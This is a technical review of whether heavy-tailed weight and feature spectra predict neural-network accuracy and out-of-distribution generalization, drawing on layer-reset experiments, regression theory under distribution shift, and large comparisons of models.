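Suppose W₁ is the identity matrix in a ReLU network, so that all eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 1. Multiplying the ith neuron's incoming weights by i^(−1/2) and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 1/i and, in a large layer, their density exponent is 2. Using i^(−1/20) instead gives an exponent of 11. The exponent therefore isn't determined by what a network computes, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this one.

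### How much accuracy the resets cost

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer found that some layers of a trained network are "robust", meaning that undoing their training has little effect on accuracy, while others are "critical". In later experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues reset layers either by re-initialization, which restores the values a layer had before training, or by re-randomization, which draws new values from the same distribution.

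They trained 100 networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of 512 neurons and six weight matrices. Average test accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average exponent lay between 3.8 and 4.8, within HT-SR's healthy range of 2 to 6. They then reset one layer at a time. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Layer | Re-initialized | Re-randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
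| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Re-randomizing any layer reduced the network to guessing, so only the re-initializations could count as "function-preserving", and even they preserved the function only partly. Re-initializing layer 4, the mildest change, raised the error rate from 3.2% to 4.6%, and re-initializing layer 2 or 6 roughly tripled it. The paper counts layer 6 as robust in one passage but elsewhere lists it among the layers whose re-initialization preserved less of the function.

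The exponents of the reset layers varied widely and were often far above 6, whether or not accuracy dropped. The average rank correlation between exponent and accuracy was −0.05.

For larger models, Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly re-randomized layers of published networks. The next table shows the average accuracy lost for each type of layer. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next words (or word fragments) predicted correctly on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

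| Model | Original accuracy | Layers re-randomized, one at a time | Points lost | Average exponent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 43.9% | Attention and feed-forward | 0.3–2.1 | 16–26 |
| GPT2 | 39.1% | Attention and feed-forward | 2.6–4.2 | 12–18 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | Attention and feed-forward | 5.2–15.4 | 23–34 |
| ViT | 79.1% | Attention | 1.3–1.7 | 13–18 |
| ViT | 79.1% | Feed-forward | 7.3–26.3 | 17–20 |
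| ResNet34 | 73.3% | Convolutions within blocks | 37.0–70.8 | 23–24 |

Unlike ResNet34, GPT2-Large is a good example of a preserved function. Re-randomizing one of the matrices that compute its attention queries, keys and values worsened performance by 0.3 points on average, while the exponents of the new matrices averaged 23. A model can evidently work well with a layer that counts as untrained under HT-SR.

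Rank correlations between exponent and accuracy were again near zero: 0.006 for ResNet34, −0.036 for ViT, −0.038 for GPT2 and −0.134 for GPT2-Large. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because every layer in the comparison was random, so the exponents differed mostly because of chance and matrix shape. HT-SR doesn't predict that such differences will track accuracy. A fairer test would compare layers with different amounts of training.

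Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether an exponent between 2 and 6 identifies resets that keep accuracy within 10% of the original. The labels on the published rates appear to be swapped, because the paper reports a false positive rate of 80% for Pythia-1B although none of its reset layers had an exponent in the range. If the labels are swapped back, the MNIST networks kept their accuracy in 44% of resets with an exponent inside the range and 39% of those outside it. For GPT2 the figures are 71% and 90%, so resets with a "healthy" exponent were, if anything, less likely to keep accuracy.

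### An untrained layer in a working model

Defenders of HT-SR can argue that a re-randomized layer is untrained, so a large exponent describes it correctly. On this view, the experiments show that some models can do without a trained layer, not that the exponent measures layers inaccurately.

This defence only partly works. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random 512 × 512 layers, and 17% of them had exponents between 2 and 6. An evaluator who relied on that range would pass about one in six of these untrained layers. The share was 8% for a ViT layer and 6% for a ResNet34 layer.

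Proponents also claim that the exponent does more than detect training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which applies HT-SR, describes it as a layer's individual contribution to the whole model's generalization. In the MNIST networks, however, layer 4 had a healthy exponent of 4.1 even though it contributed little beyond its starting values. Layer 1 was by far the most important layer, but its exponent of 4.8 was the worst of the six. Layer 1's shape may explain some of that difference, since it is the only large matrix that isn't square.

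The defence is stronger for the average over all layers, which Martin and colleagues used to compare models. The 145 GPT2-Large matrices that Mason-Williams and colleagues examined had an average exponent of 4.0. Changing one matrix's exponent from 4 to 23 would raise that average by only 0.13. In an MNIST network, replacing one middle layer with a typical random one raises the average from 4.2 to about 5.4, which is still in the healthy range. The average therefore passes the invariance test much more easily than a single layer's exponent does. But one badly damaged layer would be almost invisible in the average, even if that layer were critical.

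HT-SR's proponents do not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest is the free energy of Wilson and colleagues, whose study predates the November paper by a month. The free energy uses only the last layer, which is critical in ResNet34 and ViT, where re-randomizing it reduced accuracy to about 0.1%. With the best setting of the regularization parameter, multiplying every weight in that layer by b does not change the free energy. Rescaling individual neurons still can, but it will usually violate the theory's assumption about how the last layer fits the training labels.

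Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend measures that use data. One of them, the share of neurons that switch on in only one of the two layers, original or reset, had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. But this measure requires a known good version of the layer, which an evaluator examining an unfamiliar model would not have.

### Changing the exponents of all layers

To answer the objection about averages, Mason-Williams and colleagues also controlled the exponents of whole MNIST networks. They wrote each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions. Fixing Σ holds the exponent constant while training rotates U and V.

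They trained ten networks with exponents between 2 and 6, ten between 10 and 12, and ten between 18 and 20. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the groups, and averaged 90.2% in the last one. A network therefore doesn't need a healthy exponent to reach about 90% on MNIST. But all three groups did clearly worse than ordinary networks, so the experiment doesn't show that the spectrum is irrelevant to the last few points of accuracy, where good models differ.

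In a second experiment, the networks started with all singular values equal to 1, which gives a fitted exponent of around 100,000. Training could change only some parts of each matrix.

| Parts that training could change | Final average exponent | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 10 | 37.2% |
| Directions only | about 100,000 | 95.5% |
| U and singular values | 26 | 96.5% |
| V and singular values | 33 | 97.4% |
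| Everything | 34 | 97.5% |

The network in the last row learned the task very well, yet its average exponent was far outside the healthy range. The network with the lowest exponent performed worst. Most of the learning took place in the directions, which the exponent does not measure. However, as the fully trainable network improved over successive passes through the data, its exponent fell from 249 to 34, as HT-SR predicts. The trend within a run again reverses when different groups are compared, as it did when Martin and Mahoney pooled networks of different depths.

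In a further 410 networks, those that started with larger exponents generally ended with larger ones, and standard initialization led to final values between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the healthy range partly to common initialization methods. Their networks with starting exponents between 1 and 3 failed to learn, so the initial spectrum can affect training even if an exponent between 2 and 6 isn't required.

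These interventions show that the exponent doesn't determine accuracy, but the two can still be correlated among normally trained models. *HTMuon* (2026), for example, modifies Muon, a training algorithm, to produce heavier-tailed weight spectra. LLaMA language models and ResNets trained with the modified algorithm had lower average exponents and performed better. The LLaMA models also had smaller norms, so the improvement can't be attributed to heavier tails alone.

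### Poor fits and matrix shape

Even researchers who accept the correlation disagree about whether the exponent measures a real property of the spectrum. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) used Hill plots, which re-estimate the exponent at successive points along the tail and level off if the tail follows a power law. They concluded that three of four example layers did not have power-law tails. In one of these, from the image classifier VGG19, the local exponent rose from about one to about two for the largest values. A statistical test also rejected a power law in six of eight further cases.

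Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 MNIST networks and found that lognormal and other curves fitted every layer better than a power law did. For the large published models, most comparisons were inconclusive. In GPT2-Large, for example, the test could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal curve in any of the 145 matrices.

The exponent can be useful even when the fit is poor. Thamm and colleagues call it a heuristic tool for characterizing spectra, and a heuristic can still rank models. They also found that the directions with the largest singular values were the ones that differed from random, which supports looking for learned information in the tail. But if the tail isn't a power law, thresholds such as 2 and 6 lose much of their theoretical meaning.

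A weight matrix's spectrum also depends on its shape. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the scaled eigenvalues of a large square random matrix with unit variance range from 0 to 4. Those of a 512 × 100 random matrix, the shape of the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, range only from about 0.31 to 2.08. The narrower spectrum looks less heavy-tailed, although both matrices are random. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that this effect can make a well-trained layer look undertrained.

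Hu and colleagues' remedy, FARMS, cuts each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, combines the blocks' eigenvalues and fits the exponent to the result. They tested it on pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero to save memory, using an existing method that prunes layers with larger exponents more heavily. When they removed 80% of the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B, switching to FARMS to estimate the exponents lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4.

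This result counts in favour of HT-SR, because better estimates of the exponent led to better decisions about which layers to prune. But the gain depended on how the blocks were cut. With small blocks, perplexity ranged from 88 to 99, so some choices gave no improvement. Pruning also requires only a rough ranking of layers within one model, which is easier than predicting how the model will perform on new data.

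### Label noise

The claim that the exponent is unrelated to training is too strong, as a study of mislabelled data shows. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained 63 small networks on MNIST after replacing between 0% and 100% of the training labels, but none of the test labels, with random ones. Loftus measured a tail index, closely related to the density exponent, in a middle layer that compresses 512 features into 256. For each noise level, he fitted a line to the other 20 levels and used it to predict test accuracy at the one left out. The table gives the resulting R² and the results of a second experiment, which used clean labels and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 configurations.

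| Measure | Label noise varied | Training settings varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the weight spectrum | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Size of all the weights together | 0.044 | 0.219 |

Loftus explains the impressive results in the first column by the difference between learning a rule and memorizing exceptions. A few strong directions can represent the pattern in correct labels, but the network has to memorize random labels one by one, which spreads the changes over many directions and makes the tail lighter. A detector calibrated on artificial noise also estimated the rate of real annotation errors in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling mistakes, at 9%, with an error of 3%.

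In the second column, the tail index does slightly worse than the overall size of the weights, and neither is a good predictor. Accuracy varied only from 91.1% to 98.6%, which makes a high R² harder to achieve, but developers usually choose between models in a similarly narrow range. The tail index therefore looks more useful for detecting corrupted training data than for choosing between sound models. Detecting corruption with it still requires calibration networks and a suitable layer, and the best measure for a ResNet-18 was the effective rank of a middle layer.

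### Deleting the strongest directions

If the tail of the weight spectrum were unrelated to a network's behaviour, removing it should do no more harm than other edits of the same size. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. In selected middle and later layers, the researchers deleted the 1% of directions with the largest singular values, or two directions in an attention head with 128. The control edits had matching spectra but random directions.

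Deleting the learned directions did more damage than the average control in all 20 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. One version of the experiment changed only the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the model attends to. Deleting the learned directions there lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 57.9 to 35.1, while a random edit lowered it to 54.8.

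This is good evidence that the largest eigenvalues of a trained language model belong to directions it uses, but weaker evidence that the exponent matters. The controls had the same spectrum and differed only in direction, yet they did far less harm, so the eigenvalues alone could not have predicted the damage. Shihab and colleagues also chose layers with exponents below 2.5 and strong tails, so their main experiment doesn't show whether layers with low exponents matter more than others.

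Their results also cast doubt on how Mason-Williams and colleagues judged whether a language model had kept its function. When Shihab and colleagues edited Llama's query and key matrices, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 25.1 points, but its perplexity on WikiText rose by only 0.10. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested their reset language models only on WikiText, so GPT2-Large may have kept its ability to predict Wikipedia text after a reset and still have lost other abilities. The two interventions are not directly comparable, because the reset replaced a single matrix and the Llama edit changed nine layers at once. But similar scores on one dataset do not show that a model has kept the same function, especially on inputs unlike those in the test.

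## Whether a spectrum measured in distribution can fix the error outside it

Shihab and colleagues found that two edits with the same singular values could do very different amounts of damage, depending on which directions they affected. Distribution shift raises the same problem for feature spectra, because new data may vary along different directions from the training data. Linear regression on fixed features is the best setting for studying this, because its error has an exact formula and it closely resembles a linear probe.

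### Reweighting the same errors

Suppose a frozen network turns each input into a feature vector x with an average of zero, and the correct output is w*ᵀx plus random noise. A developer fits weights w to training data. On a new input, the prediction misses the noise-free answer by (w − w*)ᵀx. The excess error is the average square of this miss over the test data. The square equals (w − w*)ᵀ xxᵀ (w − w*), and only xxᵀ varies between inputs, so averaging gives

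excess error = (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test features. If the shift also moves the average feature vector to m, Σ gains an extra term mmᵀ.

The parameter errors w − w* do not change after training, so the test data affect only how much each one contributes to the excess error. If the test features are uncorrelated in the eigenvector basis of the training covariance, the excess error is Σ r_i e_i², where e_i is the parameter error along eigenvector i and r_i is the variance of the test data along it.

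In the following example, the training variances are 1 and 0.01 and the squared parameter errors are 0.01 and 1.

| Test data | Test variances | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1, 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Strong direction doubles | 2, 0.01 | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Weak direction grows | 1, 1 | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 |
| Directions swap | 0.01, 1 | 0.0001 + 1 = 1.0001 |

The training spectrum is the same in every row, but the error ranges from 0.02 to 1.01. In the last row the test spectrum also matches the training spectrum, so an evaluator who compared the sorted eigenvalues before and after the shift would see no change, although the error had risen fiftyfold.

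Large errors in weak directions are normal, because data that hardly vary along an axis provide little evidence about the correct weight there. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the average excess error of ordinary least squares with Gaussian features. For n examples, d features and noise of variance σ², it is

σ²/(n − d − 1) · Σ_i r_i/λ_i,

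where λ_i is the training variance along axis i. With two features, 103 examples and σ² = 1, the average squared parameter errors are 0.01/λ_i, which are the values in the example.

If the test data match the training data, every ratio r_i/λ_i is 1 and the sum is d. The in-distribution error of this estimator therefore doesn't depend on the spectrum. The spectrum affects the error only when the test data differ from the training data, and then its effect depends on the r_i.

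The training spectrum does bound the error. If the total test variance stays at 1.01, the average excess error is between 0.0101, when all the variance is in the strong direction, and 1.01, when all of it is in the weak one. The ratio between these extremes is λ_max/λ_min, here 100. A steep spectrum therefore allows a much larger error, but it doesn't show whether one is likely.

### Overlap between training and test directions

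Tripuraneni and colleagues' main results concern random-feature regression, in which a layer with random, untrained weights turns the inputs into features and training fits only a linear readout. They calculated the error for Gaussian inputs in the limit of very many examples, input dimensions and features. The error depends on the pairs (λ_i, r_i), now measured on the inputs. The training spectrum gives the λ_i but not the overlap coefficients r_i = v_iᵀ Σ v_i, where v_i is the ith eigenvector of the training covariance and Σ is the test covariance.

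Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if the total variance does not fall and r_i/λ_i never increases with λ_i, so that the test data have relatively more variance in directions where the training data had little. If the total variance stays the same and the labels are not too noisy, a hard shift never lowers the error, whatever the number of random features. But many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked this way, including two that they constructed by rearranging the four training variances.

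| Training variance | Test variance, shift A | Test variance, shift B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Under the least-squares formula, shift A multiplies the error by 2.9 and shift B multiplies it by 4.1. In the random-feature model, the number of features and the nonlinear function determine which shift is more harmful. Ranking the shifts therefore requires details of the model, even when both covariance matrices are fully known.

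Another of their theorems supports a simpler marker, the in-distribution error. Among models with more random features than training examples and no ridge penalty (a penalty on large weights), the error on shifted data is a linear function of the in-distribution error as the number of features varies. In-distribution error is therefore enough to rank these models. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues had found a similar trend in real classifiers, where one extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to bring 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a naturally shifted test set. However, the slope and intercept of the theorem's line depend on the overlap coefficients, so predicting how large the error will be on shifted data still requires information about the test data.

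### Alignment with the target

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, studied a broader class of models. Kernel regression predicts an output from the labels of similar training examples, using a function called a kernel to score the similarity of two inputs. This amounts to linear regression on a fixed, possibly infinite list of features. Very wide networks behave the same way if their features barely change during training.

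The kernel has its own eigenvalues η_j, each with an eigenfunction φ_j(x) that plays the role of a direction. For n examples, the average trained model has learned a share

nη_j / (nη_j + κ)

of the target's component along φ_j. The constant κ depends on the spectrum, the ridge penalty and n. If nη_j equals κ, for example, the model has learned half of that component.

The spectrum therefore determines how much of each component the model learns. Even in distribution, the error also depends on the size of each target component. Under shift, it also depends on the overlap matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is the average of φ_j(x)φ_k(x) over the test inputs. Without a shift, this matrix is the identity.

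Canatar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They kept the training distribution uniform and searched for test distributions that made some of the images more common. One test distribution lowered the error below its in-distribution value and another raised it above, although the training spectrum was the same for both. Experiments with a network 2,000 units wide agreed with the formula.

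Alignment matters most in directions where the training data don't vary. A model cannot learn the weight along such a direction, so if the target depends on it and the test data vary along it, some error remains however many examples the developer collects. A zero eigenvalue shows that the training data lack variation in a direction, but not whether this will cause error on the test data. In one simulation, the target used 60 of 120 directions, and training data confined to the first 30 or 40 left an error that more examples did not remove. With few examples, though, training on 40 directions worked better than training on all 60, because those 40 contained most of the target.

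The best ridge penalty also depends on alignment. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that under shift this penalty can be negative, even with a perfectly flat training spectrum, if the test covariance aligns with the target in certain ways.

Canatar and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, though their simulations match the formula closely. As they acknowledge, using it to choose training data requires knowing the test distribution. A more elaborate statistic of the training inputs would not remove that requirement. Kim (2026) gives a short argument for this in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*. Two feature maps can agree on every training input but differ on a new one, where the first returns a vector of zeros and the second returns the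 feature vector of a training example. All statistics of the training features are then the same for both maps, but the models can give different predictions for the new input. Kim uses this to prove that training-set kernel statistics and labels cannot determine how using a finite number of random features changes the average test error.

### When the same shift helps one model and hurts another

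The training spectrum plays a larger role in the work of Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*. They extended the theory of benign overfitting to test data with a different covariance. Suppose the training data have k strong directions and many weak ones, and a shift multiplies the strong variances by α and the weak ones by β. Ignoring constants, the part of the error that comes from noisy labels changes from

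k/n + n/R_k to α·k/n + β·n/R_k,

where n is the number of examples and R_k is the participation ratio of the weak directions.

With 60 examples, 10 strong directions, α = 2 and β = 0.1, the shift lowers this quantity from 0.47 to 0.36 if R_k is 200, but raises it from 0.23 to 0.34 if R_k is 1,000. The training spectrum therefore determines whether this shift helps or harms the model. A large R_k also limits the effect of growth in the weak variances, but not in the strong ones. The evaluator still has to obtain α and β from the test data or assume values for them.

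The theory assumes that the training and test covariances have the same eigenvectors. Mallinar and colleagues dropped this assumption in experiments on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance, and linear models were more accurate on them than on clean images. Noise added variance to the low-variance directions and made the models less accurate. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 did worse under both corruptions, but less so with blur. In further experiments, small networks followed the linear theory only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, which is unusual in practical deep learning.

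### Changes in the labelling rule

The formulas so far assume that the correct weights w* stay the same and only the inputs change. This is covariate shift. Patil and colleagues call a change in the relation between inputs and labels a regression shift, and a change in both a joint shift. If the correct weights become v*, the excess error is

(w − v*)ᵀ Σ (w − v*).

Even a model that learned the old rule perfectly now has an excess error of (w* − v*)ᵀ Σ (w* − v*). If the test variances are still 1 and 0.01 but the correct weight on the strong feature changes from 1 to −1, that model's excess error rises from 0 to 4. The inputs have not changed, so a feature spectrum computed from unlabelled test data would not reveal the problem either.

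Breaking a spurious cue often changes the inputs and the rule together. Let y be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let a network have one feature for the bird's shape and one for the background. In training, each feature equals y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. In the test data the backgrounds are reversed, so the background feature equals −y plus noise. The two covariance matrices are

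training: [2, 1; 1, 2]  test: [2, −1; −1, 2].

Both have eigenvalues 3 and 1. The best linear rule in training gives each feature a weight of 1/3 and classifies about 92% of birds correctly. On the test data, the two features cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. The best weights there are 1/3 and −1/3, which no one could have inferred from the training data.

If the shape feature identified every bird perfectly, the best rule would ignore the background in both settings. Reversing the backgrounds would then be a covariate shift, and the original formula would apply, but only if it used the covariance of the pictures with reversed backgrounds.

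In-distribution error can also be misleading. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a range of ridge penalties over which a stronger penalty reduces the test loss but increases reliance on the spurious feature. The study also links this reliance to the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance, but an evaluator can compute that eigenvalue only after identifying which part of the input is spurious.

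The two kinds of shift can call for opposite choices of model. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that extra random features reduce the harm from covariate shift under certain conditions. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, studied forecasts of financial returns, whose relation to economic indicators drifts over time. Extra random features increase the distortion of the error when the signal-to-noise ratio is lower in the test data. Laguerre also cites work suggesting that drift in the labelling rule can be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders.

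### Assumptions that make the training spectrum informative

An evaluator who can't observe a future shift can still assume, for example, that it consists of many small, unrelated changes, like the differences between laboratories repeating the same experiment. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, model this by dividing a population into many small groups and randomly making each one a little more or less common. The average of any quantity then moves up or down at random, by an amount proportional to its ordinary standard deviation.

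With Gaussian features, the standard deviation of the squared miss is √2 times its average. In the two-feature example, a shift that moves averages by a tenth of a standard deviation would typically give an excess error of about 0.02 ± 0.003, measured against the original labelling rule. The in-distribution error is the best forecast of the new error, and the spectrum adds little once that error is known. In Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model, the labelling rule can also drift at random, especially for rare inputs. But changing how common the existing groups are cannot create new kinds of input, so the model does not cover new classes.

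The training spectrum becomes more useful if the test covariance has a random orientation relative to the training axes. On average, every r_i then equals the mean test variance t, and the least-squares error is

σ²/(n − d − 1) · t · Σ_i 1/λ_i.

The shift now matters only through its overall scale t. For a total test variance of 1.01, t is 0.505. A model with training variances of 1 and 0.01 then has an expected excess error of 0.51, compared with 0.02 for a model whose training variances are both 0.505. Both models have an in-distribution error of 0.02, so only the spectrum distinguishes them.

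Independent noise has a similar effect. If it adds 0.1 to the variance of every feature, the expected error rises to about 0.12 for the steep spectrum and 0.024 for the flat one. This is the strongest case for a spectral warning in this setting, but it holds only if the labelling rule stays the same and most of the error comes from noisy estimates rather than from parts of the target that the model never learned. A ridge penalty weakens the effect by shrinking the noisy weights in weak directions.

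Random orientation is hard to justify for deep networks, because noise that is independent across pixels need not be independent across features. A network may suppress the noise along some feature axes and amplify it along others, and which axes these are may differ between two networks with the same feature spectrum on clean images. An evaluator could measure the r_i by adding noise to familiar images. But if those images are labeled, the labels still apply to the noisy copies, so the evaluator could measure the loss of accuracy directly.

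## Whether spectra add to in-distribution accuracy when many models are compared

In theory, a spectrum can predict error on shifted data only under assumptions that are hard to check for a deep network, but researchers can still test whether it helps in practice by comparing many real models. A correlation between a spectral marker and out-of-distribution accuracy is not enough to show that it helps, because the marker may only reflect in-distribution accuracy.

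### The residual test

A better test is to fit a line that predicts each model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, then check whether the marker predicts the residuals, the amounts by which models land above or below the line. The figures in this table are invented.

| Network | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Prediction from the line | Residual | Marker A | Marker B |
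|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 41 | 40 | +1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 74 | 42 | 44 | −2 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 78 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 82 | 54 | 52 | +2 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 86 | 55 | 56 | −1 | 50 | 2 |

Marker A ranks the networks perfectly by out-of-distribution accuracy, but its rank correlation with the residuals is 0, so a developer who already knows the in-distribution accuracies learns nothing more from it. Marker B ranks the residuals perfectly, although its rank correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy is 0. Combined with in-distribution accuracy, it gives every result in the third column.

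The test can mislead if the true relation is a curve, because the residuals from a straight line then still depend on in-distribution accuracy, and a marker like A may seem to predict them. Researchers therefore often stretch the accuracy scale near 0% and 100% (a probit transformation) before fitting the line. A small test set also makes measured accuracy noisy, so a marker that tracks the true accuracy can appear to add information when it is only correcting for that noise. Because the test needs labelled out-of-distribution data for a whole pool of models, it is useful for validating a marker before anyone relies on it where such labels are missing.

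### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported a nearly linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many models and datasets, a pattern now called "accuracy on the line". The slope and intercept depend on the pair of datasets. Researchers call a model above the line "effectively robust", so a useful marker would have to predict effective robustness.

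In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran the residual test on more than 31,000 networks, fine-tuned from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. From 36 datasets they formed 172 pairs, each with one in-distribution and one shifted dataset containing the same classes. The accuracies on the two datasets followed a clear line in only some pairs. In others, networks with almost the same in-distribution accuracy, usually close to 100%, differed widely on the shifted data. In a third group every network failed on the shifted data, and in a fourth the two accuracies were unrelated. They never found that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy were systematically worse on the shifted data.

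They then computed the residuals for each pair and correlated them with other measurements, including calibration (whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy), error under adversarial attack and error on artificially corrupted images. In-distribution error was the best single predictor that used only familiar data. Once they adjusted for it, the other measurements added little, even those that had correlated strongly with out-of-distribution error beforehand. Accuracy on the original ImageNet task was among the more informative measurements. Error on other real shifted datasets was the best predictor overall and still added information after the adjustment, but measuring it requires labelled examples from some shift, though not necessarily the one of interest.

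Wenzel and colleagues did not test any spectral marker, but several plausible measurements failed in their study, which shows how hard it is to improve on in-distribution accuracy as a predictor. Their results also show that a marker could help most when in-distribution accuracy is nearly the same for every network, because almost all the variation is then in the residuals.

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, searched for properties that might explain effective robustness. Their "spectral" measures concern the frequencies in images and in a network's responses, not eigenvalues. One measures how rapidly a network's predictions fluctuate as some of one image's frequency content is replaced with another's in 100 steps. This type of measure explained the robustness of blended versions of CLIP, an image model trained with text, better than in-distribution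 accuracy did. But no measure was consistently the best across models and shifts, or even consistently strong.

In-distribution accuracy was not always reliable either. Among CIFAR-10 networks with many weights removed, its linear trend with out-of-distribution accuracy broke down for corruptions such as pixelation and random noise. For networks made by searching for a good subnetwork within random initial weights, the trend could turn negative under high-frequency corruptions. The larger study may have found no negative trends because it used ordinary pretrained networks and mostly natural shifts.

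### Where the line breaks

Label noise can reverse the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used a version of MNIST in which each digit's colour partly gave away its label. Among networks that fitted noisy training labels exactly, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy when the colour became less reliable. The relation stayed positive with clean labels, or when training stopped before the networks had memorized the noise. The same reversal appeared in a dataset of satellite images.

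Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can result from pooling very different examples, which hides failures. They used a search method, OODSelect, to find coherent subsets of the shifted data on which the correlation breaks down. In chest X-rays, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A search for bad subsets will tend to find some, so their existence alone is weak evidence, but a subset that large is hard to dismiss. A marker could therefore fail the residual test on average accuracy and still be informative about a particular group of patients, or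 pass the test and be uninformative about that group.

The choice of performance measure also matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of a model saved during training. On familiar data, perplexity and accuracy mostly improved together. On shifted data, the version with the best accuracy had some of the worst perplexity, because training had made the model more confident, including when it was wrong. A marker that predicts loss on shifted data may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on that data.

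### 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues ran the broadest test of feature spectra so far, comparing 260 published vision models on six main datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-100, and datasets of food, flowers, scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT). For each model and dataset, they computed label-free measures from the final-layer features and trained a new least-squares readout on the same features. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the readout's test accuracy, with asterisks marking statistically significant correlations. The first row uses the distance of the decay exponent *a* from 1, which should correlate negatively with accuracy if the Goldilocks zone proposed for α-ReQ is real.

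| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food | Flowers | Places | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of *a* from 1 | 0.09 | 0.25* | −0.03 | 0.32* | 0.10 | 0.30* |
| RankMe | 0.24* | 0.22* | 0.38* | 0.09 | 0.46* | 0.42* |
| Stable rank | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.41* | 0.41* | 0.30* | −0.26* |
| Condition number | 0.33* | 0.16 | 0.27* | 0.15 | 0.37* | 0.55* |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60* | −0.63* | −0.37* | −0.76* | −0.18* | −0.21* |

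α-ReQ performs poorly. Wherever the correlation in the first row is significant, it has the wrong sign, so models with exponents further from 1 did better. The exponent also depends on the range of eigenvalues used to fit it. On the flowers dataset, the correlation between the exponent itself and accuracy was 0.32 with the standard range but −0.29 with only the first half of the spectrum. Arputharaj and colleagues see no clear theoretical reason to prefer one range.

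Intrinsic dimension did best overall, and it isn't a spectral measure. It estimates how many numbers are needed to specify a position within the feature cloud, even if the cloud is curved. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although its points vary in three directions and its covariance matrix has three non-zero eigenvalues. The estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Under simple assumptions, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has density d·μ^(−(d+1)) in d dimensions, and the maximum likelihood estimate from N points is

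d = N / Σ ln μ_i.

If ln μ averages 0.1, the estimate is 10. Lower estimates went with higher accuracy. Larger models might have both lower estimates and higher accuracy, but the correlation stayed significant on every dataset except Places after adjusting for the number of parameters. On CIFAR-100 it fell to −0.43.

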